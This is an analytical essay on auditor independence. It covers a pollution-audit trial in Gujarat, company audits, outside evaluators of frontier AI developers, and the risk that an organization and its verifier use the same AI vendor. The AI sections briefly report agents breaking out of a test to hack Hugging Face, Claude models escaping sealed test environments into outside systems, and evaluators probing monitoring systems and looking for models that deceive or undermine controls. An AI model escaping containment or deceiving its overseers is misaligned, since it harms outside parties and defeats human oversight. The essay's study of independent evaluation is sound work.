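The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers assigned 233 of the plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

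- The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

The researchers also sent technicians to plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing figures that would pass rather than measuring badly.

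Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If emissions followed a normal distribution, a change of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report, and the regulator mainly penalized extreme violations.

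The trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Random allocation stopped the plant from choosing its auditor, the fund stopped it from withholding payment, and the repeat tests made lying risky. An auditor chosen by the plant might also have become more honest if technicians had repeated its tests. The regulator adopted random allocation in 2015.

### How far the result applies to large companies

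The trial supports the general worry about letting companies choose their own auditors, because the same auditors behaved differently when they no longer depended on the plant. It is harder to say how much a similar change would improve company audits. Gujarat's old system was close to worthless, at least for particulates, so it had plenty of room to improve. The Big Four's British audits already do well in inspections, so they would probably improve less.

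A pollution reading is also easier to check than a company's accounts. A technician can put another probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and get a similar number. Much of an audit concerns estimates, such as the current value of a business bought for £100 million, and honest experts can disagree about them by tens of millions. In 2025/26 the FRC had findings in 49 per cent of the inspections that covered write-downs of this kind, most commonly about how auditors had challenged the assumptions. Inspectors can judge whether an auditor asked enough questions, but it would be difficult to design a bonus for getting the estimate right.

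Random allocation would also be a problem for large companies. A new team takes time to understand a bank or an oil company, and if the audit firm changed every year, each one would leave before it had done so. A body that appointed auditors for terms of five or seven years could avoid most of this problem. It would also have to exclude firms with a conflict of interest or no experience of the industry, and for a large bank that might leave only one or two firms to draw from.

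A public body that appointed auditors would also have to set their fees. A company may pay too much to keep its auditor friendly, but a public body under pressure to save money may pay too little, as happened with the audits of English councils. Shareholders would also have to trust the public body to understand what their company needed.

An older proposal would have an insurer choose and pay the auditor. Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, suggested in 2002 that companies should insure their shareholders against losses from false accounts. Because the insurer would have to cover those losses, it would want a strict audit and be willing to pay for one. It would also charge more to cover companies with doubtful accounts, and investors could treat a high premium as a warning. Insurers might not offer enough cover, however, since one fraud at a large company can cost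 shareholders billions.

In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority made a milder recommendation that a regulator should oversee audit committees and hold them accountable for choosing auditors on quality. The committees would still choose the auditors, and the companies would still pay them.

### When there is only one name to draw

A public appointer would need fewer willing firms than a company does, because an audit committee has to put two candidates to the board, while an appointer could manage with one. In the same example of three candidates, a company would have too few willing firms in 21.6 per cent of cases, and an appointer in only 2.7 per cent.

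In the other 18.9 per cent, only one firm is eligible, so the draw is not random. That firm can work out that it will get the audit and refuse unless the fee goes up. Gujarat had dozens of environmental auditors, so an appointer there could stop using a bad one. English councils also had an outside appointer, but this did not prevent their backlog of late audits.

Operational separation does not change the number of eligible firms, and a full split increases it only by removing conflicts of interest. Neither enables a firm that has never audited a bank to do so. If three of the Big Four have conflicts with a bank and no challenger is capable of the audit, the remaining firm gets the work regardless of who appoints the auditor. A separate payer could make that firm less anxious to please the bank's finance director, but could not replace it if its work was poor.

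## Who can audit the developers of AI

The companies that develop the most capable AI models may also have trouble finding eligible auditors. For several years, a few small organizations tested some of these models by private agreement. They looked for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and for signs that a model would deceive the people in charge of it. In 2026, a US state made yearly audits compulsory for the largest developers, and several developers promised to let outsiders in to examine their work.

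### Laws and promises

Illinois has created the firmest demand for audits. Its law, SB 315, requires "large frontier developers", the biggest companies that train the most advanced models, to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar AI safety laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit. Developers there only have to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

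The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The developer's duties include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and updating it every year, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer could presumably pass by fully following a mediocre plan. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes broader audits that examine the models' risks and how the developer manages them. Auditors will have some influence over whether the narrower or broader reading prevails. The law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants wrote for company accounts.

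California has started to organize the supply of auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes two bills that the state's governor signed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for such bodies. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the non-profit that proposed these bodies, wants the government to license them. Otherwise, he says, they could come to depend on the developers' money and start "rubber-stamping".

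The other demands are voluntary. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed a one-page accord at the White House that encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed outside evaluators in his company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

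The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already makes an exception for developers that cannot find a suitable independent evaluator. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. They can also go without if they searched early, for example through a public call, and could not appoint anyone suitable. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

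Exempting developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is sensible when evaluators are scarce, since a strict duty could stop a developer from releasing a safe model because everyone qualified was busy. But the exemption gives developers a reason not to try very hard to find one. A good evaluator may turn down a job if the developer insists on approving whatever the evaluator publishes, and the developer can then report that it found nobody. Audit law has no such exemption. If a British public company fails to appoint an auditor, the government can appoint one. When auditors of English councils ran out of time, they at least had to say so in a disclaimer.

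### Who has let whom in

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. In October, Anthropic added METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is also reviewing part of Anthropic's work, and Anthropic is in early talks with others.

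OpenAI followed on 16 November by appointing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

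The terms vary a good deal. The table's information on Anthropic comes from *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Its information on OpenAI comes from Transluce's announcement and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | Main limits on what it publishes | Source |
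|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | NDTV |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication | NDTV |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Redactions, and no information from staff interviews unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Mowshowitz |
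| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce |

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but said the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says the same of its own pilot, calling it "not comparable" to employee-level access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord when it announced the pilots. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord requires much less of OpenAI than that pledge does.

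Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most generous of these, but it is in the top tier of three. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Reuters had reported that both developers sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

### Who pays and who sells something else

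OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and that some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. Besides METR and Apollo, the assessors it names include Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5.

METR took no money from OpenAI for its report on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR relies largely on donations. It secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

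Free computing matters less than a fee because an evaluator cannot spend it on salaries, but it can still be worth a lot. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had given METR non-public access and credits for running models. It describes METR's early tests for them as informal pilots, so METR was not claiming to be any developer's auditor.

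Accenture's position is closer to that of a large audit firm. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The American rule on business relationships would bar an accounting firm with such a venture from auditing Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic has said that evaluators have no settled system of funding, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

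Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is harder to classify. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Having refused that much money, Goodfire is probably not desperate to please OpenAI, but it is awkward to criticise a company that might bid again. Goodfire's work may still be very useful to OpenAI, but the firm resembles an internal audit department more than an outside auditor.

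Other ties are personal. SE Gyges, a critic of METR's arrangement with Anthropic, quotes a METR report disclosing that some METR staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shared a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' standards.

That may overstate how strict the standards are. Rules for auditors are specific about money and close relatives, but friendships mostly come under the familiarity threat, which calls for judgement. METR could keep the people with the closest ties to Anthropic off its team there. Recruiting a team of strangers would be harder, because people who understand these models well have often worked at the companies that make them or alongside their staff.

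### Borrowing the accountants' rules

Two proposals would turn these concerns into rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for regular audits of the leading developers. The other proposal is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report on the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. In September more than 100 researchers and others signed the Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites the standard as an example of what evaluators need.

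Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having any financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

| Concern | Rule for company auditors | Rule or proposal for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Other business with the client | Britain permits only listed services and caps most fees for them. The United States bans ten services. | No financial interest beyond the fee (Illinois); no other significant commercial business (AI Evaluator Forum) |
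| Reliance on one client | In Britain, a listed client should not regularly provide more than 10% of a firm's income | New ways of paying auditors (Brundage and colleagues); funding that survives an unfavourable report (AI Evaluator Forum) |
| Moving between jobs | In the United States, a one-year wait before a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client | Cooling-off periods in both directions (Brundage and colleagues) |
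| Shopping for a lenient checker | Companies must disclose a change of auditor | Standard terms of engagement (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Hidden ties | Companies publish what they pay their auditor, including for other work | Compulsory disclosure of financial relationships (Brundage and colleagues) |

The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business is in one way stricter than the American audit rule, which lets an auditor sell a client tax advice. But it covers only "significant" business, a term the letter does not define. Accenture's joint venture with Anthropic would seem to fail the condition on any ordinary reading. The Illinois wording is less clear. If a "financial interest" means owning shares, a firm with a large consulting contract could still audit the developer, but a broader reading would rule the firm out.

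Many of the people who wrote these proposals stand to gain from them. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter. Their organizations would get more work if audits became normal, and strict rules on commercial ties would exclude some of their larger competitors. They also know better than most where developers have obstructed their work. Accountants had a large part in writing their own ethics code, for similar reasons. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body, modelled on the American audit regulator, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would at least stop auditors from policing themselves.

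### Too few clients to be independent of any

The 10 per cent limit on income from one client would be very hard to apply to AI evaluators. An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from its clients would need at least ten clients to stay within the limit, and there may not be ten developers of the most advanced models. With six clients, each would provide almost 17 per cent of the evaluator's income.

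Suppose each of those six developers pays $2 million a year. The evaluator would need total income of $20 million to meet the limit, so it would have to find another $8 million elsewhere. If it earned that by consulting for the same developers, it would be no more independent than before. It could instead test AI products for banks and hospitals, take donations or receive money from the state. No developer can cancel a donation, but a donor may own shares in a developer, so the disclosure rules would have to cover donors too.

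DeAngelo's argument for large audit firms gives little reassurance about AI evaluators, because an evaluator with six clients cannot easily risk upsetting one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this concern with CNBC, asking what happens to an auditor's business after it publishes an unfavourable report.

Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap for independent assessments so far. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The fund would make each evaluator less dependent on the developer it assesses, but evaluators would still depend on the developers as a group if developers could stop paying.

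There are also few people to do the work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six are at Anthropic. Eight teams of that size would take up nearly the whole organization, including its managers and fundraisers. METR also tests new models before release. Its *Updates* lists such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, along with several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

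Money is attracting more suppliers. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform in particular industries, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August. Large accounting and consulting firms know how to run an audit and could add staff even faster, but some of them also do business with the developers. An Illinois auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in AI safety, so a firm cannot simply reassign its financial auditors.

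By 2028 a developer may therefore have to choose between small specialists with few ties and large firms with many, and some of the specialists may be fully booked. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could subcontract or form consortia when one organization lacks the expertise. For example, an accounting firm could check the developer's controls while METR or Apollo tested the models. This would let the specialists contribute to more audits, but they would still be the only ones able to test the models, which is the hardest part, and the accounting firm's ties would still matter.

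### One evaluator for several developers

Few organizations can audit AI developers, so the same ones work with rival companies. METR is embedded at Anthropic and will assess OpenAI. Its staff spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and in October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

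An evaluator that has seen two such systems probably knows better where to look in a third. But if METR found a weakness at one developer that was likely to exist at the other, its duty of confidentiality could prevent it from warning the second developer. Audit firms face a similar problem with rival clients and usually deal with it by using separate teams, which is harder for an organization of fewer than 50 people.

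When several developers use the same evaluator, it can also make the same mistake on all their models. Suppose that six developers' models have the same dangerous ability and that an evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If six evaluators each test one model and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2⁶, or about one in 15,600. If one evaluator uses the same test on all six models and always gets the same result, the chance is one in five. The average number of models with a wrong result is the same in both cases, but with six evaluators, at least one will almost certainly find the ability and can warn about the other models.

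Faulty tests can also do damage. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity test environments that should have been sealed off and had accessed the real systems of outside organizations. METR is investigating. If several developers rely on one contractor's faulty environment, they could all have the same accident, and each might assume that the others' experience shows it is safe. An evaluator such as Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, needs someone to check its set-up as well as its findings. The contract should also state whether the evaluator or the developer is responsible for containing the model.

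The letter asks developers to use several evaluators and to let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI's four pilots partly do this, but each covers a different subject, so their findings will seldom conflict. If two organizations answered the same question, readers could better judge how reliable each was, but this would occupy two scarce teams where one might be enough.

### Depending on access instead of fees

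An evaluator that refuses payment still needs the developer to give it access. METR has fewer commercial ties to Anthropic than Accenture has, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over the company. A non-profit whose donors expect it to study the most advanced models would lose much of its purpose if the developers denied it access, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

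A British company auditor has a legal right to see the company's books at any time and to demand explanations from employees, whereas Apollo has to negotiate its access to OpenAI. Apollo can speak only to authorized employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders would struggle to tell why something was withheld.

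Informal contact is risky for staff too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an evaluator where to look.

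Developers have secrets worth protecting. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A small non-profit that holds confidential material from several leading developers is an obvious target, and it may not be able to afford the same level of security as the companies it examines.

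Access has still improved. For one review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR could then check Anthropic's reasoning, but largely from material Anthropic had prepared. Working inside Anthropic's systems should let METR's staff find things that nobody thought to show them.

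Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. They put the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second for the leading developers in the near term. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An honest evaluator today can therefore still miss what a determined developer wants to hide.

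The law can reduce this dependence. SB 315 entitles the auditor to what it reasonably needs to do the audit, so from 2028 a developer in Illinois should find it harder to punish a critical auditor by cutting off access, though it can still hire a different auditor the following year.

Government institutes do not need the developers' money. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both work with OpenAI on testing. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, develop shared methods for evaluating advanced AI. But the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial, so its members evidently do not expect to do all the testing themselves.

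An institute that relies on voluntary agreements also needs the developer's cooperation. When OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the American institute early access to its models, it was backing a bill that would have strengthened the institute's role. According to TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, this could be either an attempt to gain influence or an innocent effort to improve safety. The government that controls an institute's budget may also want its AI industry to grow quickly.

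A state institute with a legal right of access would avoid the problematic ties that private evaluators have to developers. But it would have to compete with developers for staff, and its independence from ministers would also need protection. For now, a developer that wants an outside check can choose among a few non-profits that depend on its permission, companies that may want its business, and government bodies that may not have the staff or the power to insist.

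## How often an organization and its verifier would use the same AI vendor

An organization that buys AI instead of developing it has many more possible verifiers than OpenAI or Anthropic does. But the verifier has to buy AI too, and few companies sell the most capable models. How often the two would share a vendor depends on how many vendors lead the market, how many of them each uses, and whether the verifier tries to avoid the organization's vendors.

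### Which vendors lead

In May 2026 four American companies had models near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error were several points wide, so the order means little.

Business use is more lopsided, but the published market shares come mostly from investors in the vendors. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 executives and found that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. The Decoder notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Aigazine's figures for 2025 give Anthropic 40 per cent of business use, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. These appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

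Each investor found that the company it had invested in was ahead. The investors did not necessarily cheat, because the surveys sampled different people and may have measured different kinds of use, but I would not rely on either survey to determine which company leads.

Payment records are better evidence, though they measure something slightly different. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, can see what its customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's economist (Kharazian, 2026). In January, 4.5 per cent paid Google, although that figure may miss companies that get Google's models as part of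 its office software.

These percentages are adoption rates, not market shares. A customer that spends $20 counts the same as one that spends $20 million, and one business can count towards several vendors.

### When both sides choose independently

Suppose that four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market, and that the reporter and the verifier each pick one vendor at random in proportion to those shares. Both pick the largest with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Adding the other three ways to match gives

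0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

This probability is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index with the shares written as fractions instead of percentages. In a market that scores 3,000 on the usual scale, the chance of a match is therefore 30 per cent. With four vendors, the chance is lowest when their shares are equal, at 25 per cent.

The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent of their spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each. Those shares imply that an organization and its verifier would use the same vendor about 35 per cent of the time. The figures from the other survey, which put Anthropic first, imply about 28 per cent. Which vendor leads makes little difference to the chance of a match.

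There are two reasons to doubt these estimates. First, spending shares mostly describe the biggest buyers, and a typical company may choose differently. In Ramp's data, 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from all the businesses covered. Second, the relevant market shares are those for the particular job, rather than for all business use. If one model is clearly best at reading contracts, accountants and auditors will both tend to choose it, even if programmers prefer another. If vendors' shares for that job were 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, an organization and its verifier would use the same vendor 52 per cent of the time.

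### When each side uses several vendors

Many organizations use more than one vendor. If there are n equally likely vendors, the reporter uses r of them and the verifier uses v, the chance that they have at least one in common is

1 − C(n − r, v) / C(n, v)

where C(n, v) is the number of ways to choose v vendors from n. Take four vendors and a reporter that uses two. A verifier that uses one has an even chance of picking one of the reporter's. A verifier that uses two can choose among six pairs, only one of which avoids both of the reporter's vendors, so it overlaps five times in six.

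| Reporter's vendors (of four) | Verifier's vendors | Chance they share at least one | Chance the reporter uses all of the verifier's vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |

Buying AI from several vendors has quickly become common. In January 2026, 16 per cent of Ramp's customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). They made up about a third of the businesses that paid for any AI. By October, at least 28.6 per cent of businesses, and at least half of those that bought AI, must have paid both, because the two vendors' adoption rates add up to 85.4 per cent and only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid any AI vendor.

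The same figures imply a chance of roughly 62 to 88 per cent that two businesses picked at random from those that pay for AI both pay OpenAI or both pay Anthropic, depending on how many customers the two vendors share. In January, 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. If that was still true in October, the chance would be about 75 per cent.

This is far above the figure of about 30 per cent for single vendors, but it is a much weaker kind of match, because the vendor that matters for an audit of the accounts is the one whose model runs the ledger. Ramp suggests that a company's engineers may prefer one model and its sales team another. An auditor and a client might both pay Anthropic while the client's ledger runs on an OpenAI model and only its programmers use Claude.

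### Different models, shared suppliers

Two organizations that use different model vendors may still depend on the same companies further up the supply chain. Model vendors rent most of their computing power, and some of the companies they rent from sell rival models.

Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, in October 2026, gives an unusually full list of suppliers. The disclosed contracts total about $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and the seven suppliers include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of about $0.9 billion a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the SpaceXAI agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all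 the capacity is ready. SpaceXAI also makes Grok, a competitor to Claude.

Some suppliers are also investors. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). An auditor that switched from Claude to Gemini to be independent of its client's vendor would be buying from one of that vendor's investors.

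Competition authorities noticed this pattern earlier. In 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 AI partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries on financial risks, has warned about banks' dependence on a few AI suppliers.

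In the earlier example, the chance of a shared model is 30 per cent. If the vendors with 40 and 20 per cent of the market rent from the same cloud company and the other two use separate ones, the chance of a shared cloud is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 per cent.

The main risk of a shared cloud is that a data centre failure could stop the client's bookkeeping and the auditor's testing on the same day. It would not make two different models misread the same maintenance contract. Shared chips matter even less to an audit, though a shortage could raise every vendor's prices at once.

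### Choosing a different vendor on purpose

All these calculations assume that the verifier ignores which vendor the reporter uses, but it doesn't have to. An auditor that knows the medical-equipment distributor keeps its ledger on vendor A's model can run its own tests on vendor B's. The chance of a match is then zero, however concentrated the market is, as long as vendor B's model is available and good enough.

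A verifier that uses several AI vendors is more likely to share one with the organization it checks, but also more likely to have one that the organization does not use. If each side picks two of four vendors at random, they share at least one 83 per cent of the time, but the organization uses both of the verifier's vendors only 17 per cent of the time.

Cost is unlikely to stop auditors from using a second vendor's models. By September 2026, American businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), 41 per cent less than in March, according to Fortune (2026), citing Ramp. If a contract runs to 20,000 tokens, reading 1,000 contracts would cost about $14 with one vendor's model and about $28 with two, a trivial part of an audit fee. The auditors would also have to spend time on every case where the models disagreed.

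The problem is more serious when the reporting organization already uses every vendor its verifier has. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* covers businesses that buy through model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models from one account. Among these businesses, 85.8 per cent also used OpenAI, 93.2 per cent used Anthropic and 96.4 per cent used at least one of them, so 82.6 per cent must have used both. Their median spending on AI per employee was about 23 times that of the median business that buys AI. If any existing companies resemble an AI-run organization, these probably do. An auditor that had approved only OpenAI and Anthropic could seldom choose a vendor that such a client did not already use.

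If an organization uses models from vendors A and B, its verifier could still avoid a match on each task, for instance by using B's model to check the entries A's model made, and the reverse. This requires a record of which model made each entry. A system that switches between models to save money may not keep that record unless someone asks for it before the year begins.

It is harder to tell whether a client and its auditor use the same AI vendor when the model is built into software they bought. The client may not know whose model its bookkeeping package uses to read contracts, and the package's supplier may change vendors from month to month. Auditing standards require an auditor to understand the client's computer systems, so the auditor has good grounds to ask. But the client may have to ask its supplier, and the auditor has the same difficulty with the tools it buys.

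Contracts seem to be less of a barrier. Businesses that had signed or seen deals with OpenAI and Anthropic told Ramp's economist that customers had the stronger position. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* concludes that the contracts are not particularly restrictive. This is hearsay from an unknown number of companies, but it is consistent with how many companies pay both vendors.

Security approval may take longer than signing a contract. An audit firm holds its clients' payrolls, unpublished results and legal correspondence. Before it sends any of this to a new vendor, it must find out where the vendor stores the data, who can read it and whether the vendor may train models on it. Some clients will also want to be consulted. A large firm can review a vendor once and use the result for thousands of audits, while a small firm may manage to approve only one vendor. For small firms, the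 relevant rows in the table are those where the verifier uses one vendor, so the chance of having no alternative equals the chance of an overlap.

### What the Big Four have signed

The Big Four can afford several AI vendors, and their public announcements suggest that they use more than one. In July 2023 KPMG committed $2 billion over five years to Microsoft's cloud and AI services. EY launched its own AI platform that September, after investing what it said was $1.4 billion, and had early access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. PwC became OpenAI's largest business customer in May 2024, when it bought ChatGPT Enterprise for about 100,000 staff in the United States and Britain. In October 2025 Deloitte said it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 people, Anthropic's largest business deployment at the time.

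The sums aren't comparable. KPMG's covers cloud services as well as AI, EY's includes its own development work, and neither PwC nor Deloitte gave a price. All four have probably signed further contracts since.

These deals cover the whole firm, not just audits, and some are also meant to win consulting work. KPMG expected its Microsoft alliance to bring in as much as $12 billion, six times what it had promised to spend. PwC's agreement made it the first company to resell ChatGPT Enterprise. A firm in that position wants its clients to use the vendor's models, and its consultants may have installed the same model at a company that its auditors will check a few years later. As with other jointly sold software, conflict rules would still let PwC audit a company that had bought the model from another seller.

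Reselling a vendor's products also affects which firms can audit that vendor. Deloitte audits Microsoft and uses its software, which the American rule on business relationships allows because buying the software is an ordinary purchase. PwC almost certainly could not audit OpenAI while reselling its product. Anthropic needed audited accounts to offer its shares to the public, and any firm that sold Claude-based products jointly with it would have had to stop in order to do the audit.

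The vendors face the same shortage of auditors as a large bank, for much the same reason. Each alliance between a vendor and one of the Big Four leaves that vendor with one fewer candidate to audit it. If all four firms helped to sell one vendor's models, none could audit that vendor without first giving up the sales business, and the more popular the models became, the more business a firm would have to give up. The SEC's chief accountant seems to have had arrangements like these in mind when he said that AI partnerships complicated the rule.

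Audit regulators have said less about suppliers that an auditor and its client share. The international standard on quality management requires an audit firm to make sure that technology from outside suppliers is suitable for its audits, but this test covers only the auditor's own tool. A model could pass even if it also wrote the client's ledger. In June 2025 the FRC reviewed how the six largest British firms approve automated tools, and found that they did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. A firm that doesn't measure this would struggle to notice if its tests worked less well at clients that use the same AI vendor.

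### OpenAI and Cursor

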